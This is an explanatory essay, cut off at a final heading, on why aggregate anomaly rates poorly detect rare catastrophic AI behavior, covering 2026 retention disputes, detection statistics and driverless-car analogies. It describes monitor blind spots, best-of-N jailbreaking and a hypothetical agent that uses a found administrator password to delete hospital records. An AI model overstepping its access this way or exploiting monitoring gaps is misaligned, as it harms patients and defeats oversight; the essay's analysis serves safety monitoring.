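# What aggregate anomaly rates can and cannot reveal about rare catastrophic AI behavior

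## What a rate-only monitor records

Companies monitor their AI systems after release because testing beforehand cannot cover everything that users will ask, or everything that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) will do with real accounts and data. Most of this monitoring is automatic. A classifier, often a smaller AI model, scans the traffic and flags whatever looks like misuse or misbehavior. A person may then read the flagged conversation. If nobody does, the only output is how often the classifier flagged something.

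The anomaly rate is the number of flagged sessions divided by the number of all sessions in a period. A session is one conversation or one agent task, and a flag is the classifier's mark on a single session. Rate-only telemetry is monitoring data that contain counts or rates of flags and nothing about individual sessions. It is appealing because a monthly percentage reveals almost nothing about any one user. But it is poorly suited to catastrophic events, meaning sessions in which the AI system's behavior causes, or nearly causes, very severe harm. Such an event might occur once in millions of sessions, and a rate averages over all of them.

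In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million sessions a month, and its classifier flags one in 1,000. This produces 10,000 flags a month, an anomaly rate of 0.1%. The base rate of catastrophic events, meaning their frequency among all sessions, flagged or not, is one in 10 million. The provider should therefore expect one such event a month on average, though some months will have none and others two or three.

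### From a session to an alarm

Suppose this month's catastrophic event begins when a customer asks an agent to repair a failing backup job. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to get into a hospital's records system, and deletes the records to free up space. While the session runs, the provider's servers handle nearly everything an investigator would want: the customer's instructions, the model's replies, and each command and its result. The harm to patients, however, happens outside the transcript.

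The classifier labels the session yes or no, usually by computing a score and flagging the session if the score passes a threshold. The type of harm detected and the score are lost unless the provider stores them separately. If the classifier misses the session, the monitor counts the deletion as one of 9.99 million ordinary sessions, and no later step can recover it. A detector's recall is the share of real events it flags.

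If the classifier flags the session, the flag is identical to the one it puts on a security class's practice exercise. A flagged harmless session is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real events. In the example, precision for catastrophic events is at best about one in 10,000, though some of the other flags may mark real but milder problems.

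The counting step discards the most information. Ten million yes-or-no marks take up about 1.25 megabytes, while their total fits in three bytes. The total doesn't show which sessions were flagged, whose accounts they came from, or what order they came in. Ten thousand flags can be distributed among 10 million sessions in more than 10^34,000 ways, all with the same total. When an attacker spreads harm over several sessions that each look unremarkable, counting erases the pattern if the classifier hasn't already missed it.

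Dividing flags by traffic makes busy and quiet months comparable, but a reader who sees only the rate cannot tell 10,000 flags in 10 million sessions from 10 flags in 10,000. The rate also changes when traffic does. If a new customer adds another 10 million routine, unflagged sessions to the larger case, the rate halves to 0.05%, even though the hospital's records are still lost.

Before releasing the figure, the provider may add random noise or withhold small numbers so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarizing how people use its models, drops groups below a minimum size. Ordinary rounding can hide just as much. The flag on the hospital session raises the count from 9,999 to 10,000, but every count from 5,000 to 14,999 rounds to "0.1%" at one decimal place. Monthly release also adds a delay. If a deletion on the 2nd shows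 up in the figure at all, readers see it about four weeks later.

Finally, a person or program compares the new rate with earlier ones and decides whether it has changed. An alarm is a decision, based on a statistical test, that the rate has changed. It is a false alarm if behavior has not changed. A false alarm is an error about the whole month, whereas a false positive is an error about one session. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when behavior has changed by a given amount, and its detection limit is the smallest number of extra events it detects with a stated power.

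An alarm is also only a yes-or-no signal covering 10 million sessions at once. Flags might increase because the model has started to behave worse, because users are trying more things, or because an engineer updated the classifier. To find out which, somebody has to read some of the sessions, but the recipient of rate-only telemetry doesn't have access to them.

### Rates, case-level signals and content

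There is a middle level between the percentage and the transcript. A case-level signal is a notice about one session or account that gives a category and a severity but no content, something like "unauthorized access, severe." In the running example, the levels of access compare like this:

| Access | What arrives each month | What the recipient can do about the hospital session |
|---|---|---|
| Rates only | One figure, 0.1% | Notice a change in the total, if the change is big enough |
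| Case-level signals | 10,000 notices | Find the account and suspend it or call the customer, if the classifier flagged the session and graded it correctly |
| Content | 10,000 flagged transcripts, or all 10 million | Read what the agent did, clear wrong flags, search again for what the classifier missed |

Moving from rates to case-level signals provides most of the gain in detecting rare events. One notice with the top severity grade stands out among thousands of mild ones, whatever that month's total. However, the recipient cannot check the notice, because one about the hospital session may be identical to one about a security tester who had the hospital's permission. Telling them apart requires the content of the sessions.

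These levels describe what a particular recipient gets, and one deployment can have recipients at every level. A program may read everything while the customer's security team reads the flagged sessions, the provider's staff see notices, and the public sees a percentage once a year. Marketing language tends to obscure these differences. In *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the technology consultancy Convective pointed to the word "personnel" in OpenAI's promise that its personnel cannot review customer content. The promise covers people, but automated systems still process the text.

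Some monitors record less than content because law and contracts limit what many businesses may hand over. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 of those customers. Strict rules govern who may see their privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they already have staff trained and cleared to see it. If a new vendor stores their data, they must also notify all their own customers and update contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds European data-protection law and the sector rules on health and financial records to these constraints.

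Providers also have a commercial motive, since customers under such rules will not buy models that require data storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models while the company insisted on storing their data.

### The 2026 dispute over data retention

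That insistence was new in 2026. Until then, eligible business customers could get zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. Classifiers still checked requests during processing, and providers could keep the results without the text. Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. A provider that keeps only these results can count flags and act on them, but it can't go back and read the flagged sessions.

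Anthropic decided that this was no longer enough. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that from June 9 the company required 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable class of models, which includes Claude Fable 5. Customers with zero-retention agreements had to turn on retention in each workspace where they wanted to use these models, but kept zero retention in their others. The stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. On the scale above, the provider has the content, but access to it is restricted. By default no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated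 flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But it called the requirement essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

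OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow. On August 19, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said that the most serious risks do not always show in a single interaction. It listed people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another.

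OpenAI objected to the remedy, retention by the provider, because it conflicts with many organizations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. Under Private Safety Processing, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. A version still in development at the time would keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyze related interactions together. When they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive only the alert's category and severity, and can decide on that basis whether to take action against the account. The customer receives the full alert, investigates using its own records, and may share material with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

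Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that a monitor has to look across sessions, but differed over whether the provider's own staff must be able to see the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described a similar difference in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. The Next Web noted that The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

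The gap closed within two weeks. The day after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas wrote that his company had been working on monitoring inside customers' infrastructure and that the two firms had arrived at "the same solution," The Stack reported. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them.

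Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that human review of flags still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. The new design keeps that review but moves it from the provider's staff to the customer's. This looks like a good trade for most cases, but each customer's staff can read only that customer's sessions and the provider's staff can read none, so no one can read sessions across customers unless the customers agree to share them.

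Both systems are now in use, at an early stage. Convective says a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing began on September 22. OpenAI lists it in its developer documentation, requires customers who use it with zero retention to set up their own storage, and reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, it produces a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses and that a security team can pull into its usual monitoring software. The cases cover agents that exceed their users' intentions as well as deliberate misuse, so the hospital session would be in scope.

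Neither system is close to rate-only, because in both, software reads the content and produces signals about particular cases. OpenAI's staff receive case-level signals, while the customer receives case-level signals and can also look up the content. Anthropic has ruled out its staff reading the content, but its announcement did not specify which signals, if any, the company receives.

For rare events, how much of the traffic is kept for later review matters at least as much, and arrangements that are all called "retention" differ on this. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells both companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. (Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention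 on the Fable models until the end of December 2026.) In the running example, the first policy would store 10 million sessions and the second 10,000. If the classifier missed the hospital session, only the full store would contain it, and a better classifier or a phone call from the hospital could still lead someone to it there.

Private Safety Processing writes an encrypted 30-day record to the customer's storage when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling policy selects one, according to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide. An interaction that the classifier does not refer is therefore recorded only if the sampling policy selects it or the customer keeps its own logs.

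Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI's central claim is that the system traces patterns across interactions while no one at the company reads them. The Next Web observed in August that nobody outside the company could test this claim until OpenAI published the technical white paper it had promised for September. That paper does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible but hard to verify. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposed encryption and remote attestation (a way for hardware to prove which software it is running) as stronger guarantees than policy alone. The talk listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. In late November, OpenAI began to pilot a similar approach. *OpenAI Starts Testing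 Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them.

Attestation could show a customer that the right monitor is running, but it would not show a regulator, an insurer or the public what the monitor has found. These outsiders have no right to see the content under any of these arrangements, and the case-level signals go to the provider and the customer. The easiest thing for the provider or the customer to give an outsider is a total, perhaps with a percentage.

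## How many sessions it takes to see a rare event

How much a total can show depends first on how many sessions it covers. To isolate the effect of sample size, suppose the provider's classifier flags every catastrophic event and no harmless sessions. No real classifier is this accurate, but under this assumption the monthly count equals the number of catastrophes.

Let p be the probability that any one session is catastrophic. A session then passes without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If sessions are independent of each other, n of them in a row pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

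1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation is very accurate when p is tiny and n is large, and np is the expected number of events. In the running example, p is one in 10 million and n is 10 million, so np is 1 and the chance of seeing at least one event in a month is 63%. The count is zero in the other 37% of months, even though the system is just as dangerous in those months.

A clean month is therefore weak evidence of safety. The chance of a clean run of n sessions, e^(−np), falls below 5% when np is above about 3. So after n sessions with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One clean month, or 10 million sessions, rules out only rates above about 3 in 10 million. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million takes 30 million clean sessions, or three months.

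A system's true catastrophe rate has to be well below one in 10 million for it to have a good chance of passing that test. At exactly one in 10 million, it would complete 30 million sessions without a catastrophe only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 134 million. A single catastrophe during the test raises the number of sessions required from 30 million to about 47 million.

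Tests before release are far smaller than this. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, an evaluation might cover thousands of examples. A test of 5,000 would have a one in 2,000 chance of including an event as rare as the one in the running example. OpenAI's researchers have tried replaying real conversations with a model before its release. But The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that risks that appear once in tens of millions of conversations are still hard to catch this way. Estimates of rates that low have to come from extrapolation or deployment.

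### What it costs to notice a doubled rate

Now suppose catastrophes become twice as common. The provider wants an alarm that goes off by mistake in no more than 5% of months. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when the expected number is known. With one event expected a month, three or more happen by chance in 8% of months, so the provider has to set the threshold at four. After the rate doubles, the count reaches four in only 14% of months.

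A doubled rate is easier to detect over a longer period. Over nine months the provider expects nine events, and 15 or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the expected total is 18 and the chance of reaching 15 is 79%, close to the 80% power researchers commonly aim for. Detecting a doubled rate therefore takes roughly nine months, during which the model would cause about 18 catastrophes.

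The same calculation for other changes gives:

| New rate, compared with the old | Months of counting | Threshold for an alarm | Catastrophes expected by then | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 4 or more | 10 | 99% |
| 3 times | 3 | 7 or more | 9 | 79% |
| 2 times | 9 | 15 or more | 18 | 79% |
| 1.5 times | 30 | 40 or more | 45 | 79% |
| Half | 20 | 12 or fewer | 10 | 79% |

Large increases show up quickly, but a 50% increase takes two and a half years to detect. A provider that halves the rate needs 20 months of counting to show it, because a safer system produces fewer events to count. Checking the running total every month would catch some increases sooner, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the provider would have to raise the threshold.

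More traffic shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the harm, because the test's power depends on the number of events, not on how quickly they occur. With 100 million sessions a month, the provider could detect a doubled rate in about four weeks, but the expected number of catastrophes would still be 18.

The basic limitation of counting catastrophes is that the count changes only after one has happened. Counting can still help disprove a strong safety claim. If the provider had claimed a rate of one in a billion, the chance of any catastrophe in a given month would be 1%, so a single catastrophe in the first month, such as a hospital losing its records, would be good evidence that the claim was wrong.

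### Aircraft software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same formula to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement was at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing a single copy for that long would take 1.14 million years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years, and the one failure expected in that time would be too few for a good estimate.

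Fixing bugs during testing did not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen with each bug removed. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the required failure rate and calculated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

AI providers are in a better position because sessions are short and many run at once, so they can collect 30 million sessions in months. Their situation is closer to that of driverless car companies, whose large fleets build up experience on public roads, where each failure hurts someone.

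*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

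If deaths do occur, the cars must drive many more miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating it and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

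Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the first of these distances. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the 275-million-mile figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counted two fatal crashes in roughly the first 127 million of Waymo's miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

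Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are too few to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper interviewed, calculated a worse rate than the average American driver's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* puts the 2024 national average at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, well inside that range. Waymo's cars could therefore be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

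For more common crashes, the existing mileage is enough. By Waymo's count, its cars had roughly 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, needed only about 50 million miles to find a clear difference in crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

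An AI provider can likewise measure mild failures precisely within weeks while knowing very little about catastrophic ones. Those measurements don't by themselves show whether mild failures predict catastrophic ones.

### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three uses only the number of clean sessions, but a provider usually knows more than that from testing the model and watching earlier ones in use. It can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. The provider starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believes about the rate before counting, and updates it as sessions come in.

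In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how a period without failures should change such beliefs. They began with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After a period of length t₀ without failures, this observer's probability of getting through a further period t without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The probability of getting through another period of the same length is therefore 50%, however long that period is. In the running example, after three months without a catastrophe, the observer would still put the chance of one in the fourth month at 25%.

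Getting a lower upper bound from the same number of sessions requires a stronger prior. One simple kind of prior has the same effect as having already seen b clean sessions. With it, the upper bound after n real clean sessions is 3/(b + n) instead of 3/n. Suppose the provider's engineers think their testing is equivalent to 270 million clean sessions. After 30 million real ones, they can claim an upper bound of one in 100 million. This is ten times lower than the rule of three gives, but nine-tenths of the sessions counted come from the engineers' own opinion of their testing.

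A strong prior also limits how much a catastrophe raises the estimated rate, so the engineers will be slow to find out if they were wrong about their testing. If one of those 30 million sessions turns out to be catastrophic, their updated estimate is one in 150 million, while an observer without their prior would estimate one in 15 million.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short test adds little confidence when the target is demanding. In their example, the software must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. An observer would have to be almost convinced before the test to believe afterward that the software meets this requirement. With one of the priors they tried, 1,000 hours without failure raised the probability of surviving a million hours only from 45.8% to 50%.

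A good record with similar products doesn't justify much confidence either. If a company's method has worked every time in n projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it works the next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that has built five safe models, the chance that the sixth isn't safe enough is therefore one in seven. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the sixth model resembles the others and that all five were as safe as required.

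Other engineers have been more willing to work with such evidence. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expected expert judgment to remain part of arguments about dependability and looked for cautious ways to use it. Littlewood and Strigini described British nuclear industry guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety systems.

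### Shared triggers and changed conditions

These calculations assume that sessions are independent and equally likely to end in disaster. This assumption fits AI models poorly. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

Suppose the maker of a popular backup program releases an update with a misleading error message, and the message leads the model to delete live records. No session before the update contains the message, so the provider could not learn how the model responds to it from 30 million clean sessions, or even 300 million. After the update, agents at dozens of hospitals could make the same mistake on the same day.

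Suppose catastrophes still average one a month, but all come from triggers like this one. Each month has a one in 24 chance of a trigger, which causes 24 catastrophes when it appears. Three clean months would then happen 88% of the time, compared with 5% if catastrophes were independent. The useful sample is three months, and the 30 million sessions within them add almost nothing. To show with 95% confidence that trigger months are rarer than one in 24, the provider would need about 70 clean months, or nearly six years.

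Waymo's cars had a failure of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Zipper describes many of the cars freezing at the same time and blocking major intersections. Counting each stopped car as a separate failure would greatly overstate how much anyone learned about the chance of another mass stoppage.

Using several different systems helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli described an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A company that has one AI model check another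 therefore can't multiply their failure rates to find how often both will fail.

Testing also can't easily establish that two systems fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure.

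The system being measured also changes over time. Koopman told Zipper that driverless car companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a new version could be much more dangerous than the one that built up the record. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its versions, since separating them would leave too few for each comparison. Both positions are reasonable, and an AI provider faces the same choice. A provider that replaces its model every three months retires each one just as its clean record reaches 30 million sessions, and a nine-month test for a doubled rate covers three different models.

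A system's work can change even when its software stays the same. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, cite a study of an early driverless fleet in San Francisco. During testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into busier areas, and the crash risk that human drivers would have faced on the same routes rose to more than 30% above that average. A clean record from the testing period would have made the later service look safer than it was. An AI system might similarly move from answering questions to running long tasks with access to real accounts. After incidents with a long-running model it was using internally, OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match real deployment in the mix and length of its tasks.

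Only sessions in which the catastrophe could have happened count toward the sample size. Suppose an agent came across a working administrator's password in only 40 of the provider's 30 million clean sessions. For the danger that destroyed the hospital's records, the sample size is then 40, and the upper bound on the chance that an agent that finds such a password misuses it is about 7%. Rate-only telemetry doesn't show whether there were 40 such sessions or 40,000, so someone would need access to the sessions to count them.

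## False positives and the detection limit

Real classifiers miss some catastrophic sessions and flag many harmless ones. Let b be the base rate of catastrophic events, r the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate. The expected anomaly rate is:

b × r + (1 − b) × f

The first term counts flags on catastrophic sessions, and the second counts flags on all other sessions, which we treat as harmless for simplicity, even if they have milder problems. Suppose the provider's classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. In a month of 10 million sessions, one of them catastrophic on average, the provider should expect 0.9 flags from the first term and 10,000 from the second. If catastrophes became twice as common, the expected total would rise from 10,000.9 to 10,001.8.

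### Precision when events are rare

Bayes' rule turns the same quantities into the classifier's precision:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For this classifier, precision is about one in 11,000. A dedicated catastrophe detector with the same 90% recall but only one false positive per million sessions would produce 10 false flags and 0.9 real ones a month, so its precision would be 0.9/10.9, or about 8%. Perfect recall would raise that only to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%. For half the flags to be real, the detector could make only one false positive per 11 million sessions.

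The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive result. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people.

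Axelsson then applied the argument to software that detects intrusions into computer networks. In Axelsson's example, a small installation logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. That makes intrusions 200 times as common as catastrophes in the running example. If a detector had perfect recall and one false positive per 100,000 events, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. With one false positive per 1,000 events, staff would get 100 false flags a day and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false positives, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a detector can be. Studies of people who run power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting a warning system well before half its warnings are false.

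### The detection limit of the rate

The anomaly rate is hard to interpret because the number of false positives varies from month to month. If the classifier produced exactly 10,000 false positives every month, the provider could subtract them and count the true positives that remained, even if precision were low.

Under the Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value, so 10,000 expected flags have a standard deviation of 100. To keep false alarms to 5% of months, the provider has to set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the expected count, at about 10,165. For 80% power, the new expected count has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. The detection limit is therefore:

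(1.64 + 0.84) × √10,000 ≈ 250 extra flags

At 90% recall, it would take about 280 extra catastrophes in one month to produce the extra flags. A single flagged catastrophe raises the count by a hundredth of a standard deviation and the chance of an alarm from 5% to 5.1%. The provider needed about nine months to notice a doubling in the rate of catastrophes with a perfect detector, but would need about 6,400 years with this classifier.

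More traffic should help, because the standard deviation grows more slowly than the count. With a billion sessions a month, the provider would expect a million flags. The detection limit would be 2,500, or 0.25% of expected flags instead of 2.5%. Catastrophes would have to become about 29 times as common to reach that limit, rather than about 280 times.

### A baseline that moves

That calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same and the count varies only by chance. If the rate instead rises by 3%, from 0.1% to 0.103%, the classifier produces 300 extra flags, and the test raises an alarm about 91% of the time even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. A 3% fall would offset 300 flags on real catastrophes.

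Changes of this size are ordinary. Anthropic has repeatedly updated its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions, which flagged 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% of production queries. In 10 million sessions, those rates would give 7,300, 3,800, 3,600 and 5,000 flags. Even the smallest step, from 3,800 to 3,600, exceeds the detection limit of about 150 flags at that level.

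New users can have the same effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in one standard test for AI models and 26% in a harder one. If real sessions resembled the harder test, 1,000 extra sessions from advanced chemistry students, or one session in 10,000, would add 260 flags.

Users may give a new model longer documents or tasks, which a classifier built for short ones can misclassify. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and one common design flagged too many harmless long inputs. The researchers designed new probes to handle long inputs, and Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

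Definitions also change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. It cautioned that small differences in measurement could change such low figures significantly, and that later figures might not be comparable. Even the possible signs of psychosis or mania are a thousand times as common as catastrophes in the running example.

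Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. Suppose the false-positive rate drifts from month to month with a standard deviation of 3% of its usual value. Drift alone gives the count a standard deviation of 300 flags. Variances add, so the total is 100² + 300² = 100,000, ten times the Poisson variance. The standard deviation rises from 100 flags to 316, and the detection limit rises from 250 flags to about 790.

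Drift also removes most of the benefit of more traffic, because it grows in proportion to the number of sessions:

| Sessions a month | Expected flags | Detection limit, chance only | Detection limit with 3% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 250 (2.5%) | 790 (7.9%) |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 790 (0.79%) | 7,500 (7.5%) |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 2,500 (0.25%) | 75,000 (7.5%) |

Flags that arrive in clusters also cause overdispersion. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that tried to use the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Suppose every source of flags, whether a spammer or a curious student, produces 25. The month's 10,000 flags then come from 400 sources. The number of sources has a standard deviation of 20, so the number of flags has a standard deviation of 25 × 20 = 500, and the detection limit is over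 1,200.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An AI model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled items a day in each of three policy areas, and the company compares weekly averages. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest change it can typically detect is between 5% and 6.5% of the average.

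Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for this limit as a best case, because errors on nearby days tend to be similar. If the correlation between errors were 0.5 from one day to the next and halved with each further day, a weekly average would have a standard deviation 56% larger than in the formula. In many policy areas, daily movements came less from sampling than from changes in what people were posting and from inconsistent labeling, which a larger sample does not fix.

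A provider can remove some of the drift, but only if it has access to the content. It could run the old and new versions of a classifier on the same traffic and rescale the earlier figures. When an alert goes off at Pinterest, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that anything has changed.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can try to work back from the anomaly rate to the base rate. Let p be the anomaly rate that the provider observes. Solving the formula for the anomaly rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening:

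estimated base rate = (p − f) / (r − f)

Researchers now use it to correct AI models that grade other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. It works well for common problems. If 1% of sessions have a problem and the provider's figure for f is wrong by 1% of its value, the estimate changes by only about 0.1% of its value.

In the running example, the correction gives 112 catastrophes a month instead of one if the provider's figure for f is 1% too low, and minus 110 if it is 1% too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction in a study of scientific peer review, replaces negative estimates with zero. A provider that did this could report zero catastrophes or 112, depending on whether its figure for f was 1% too high or 1% too low.

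*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, as it is for a classifier that barely separates good from bad. Here r − f is large, at 0.9, but the correction is still unstable because p and f are almost equal. To measure f with a standard error no bigger than the catastrophes' contribution to p, the provider would have to check about 120 billion harmless sessions, or a thousand years of traffic.

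Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected figure and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, false positives make up 99.99% of the measured rate.

Missed events also weaken the evidence from clean months. If a detector finds only a share r of catastrophes, n sessions tell the provider as much as n × r sessions would with perfect recall. The rule of three's upper bound of 3/n therefore becomes:

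3 / (n × r)

If 30 million sessions are clean, meaning that somebody has checked every flag and found no catastrophe, a detector with 90% recall supports an upper bound of one catastrophe in 9 million sessions. A detector with 20% recall supports a bound of only one in 2 million. Someone who sees only the number of flags cannot know whether the sessions were clean.

### How accurate deployed classifiers are

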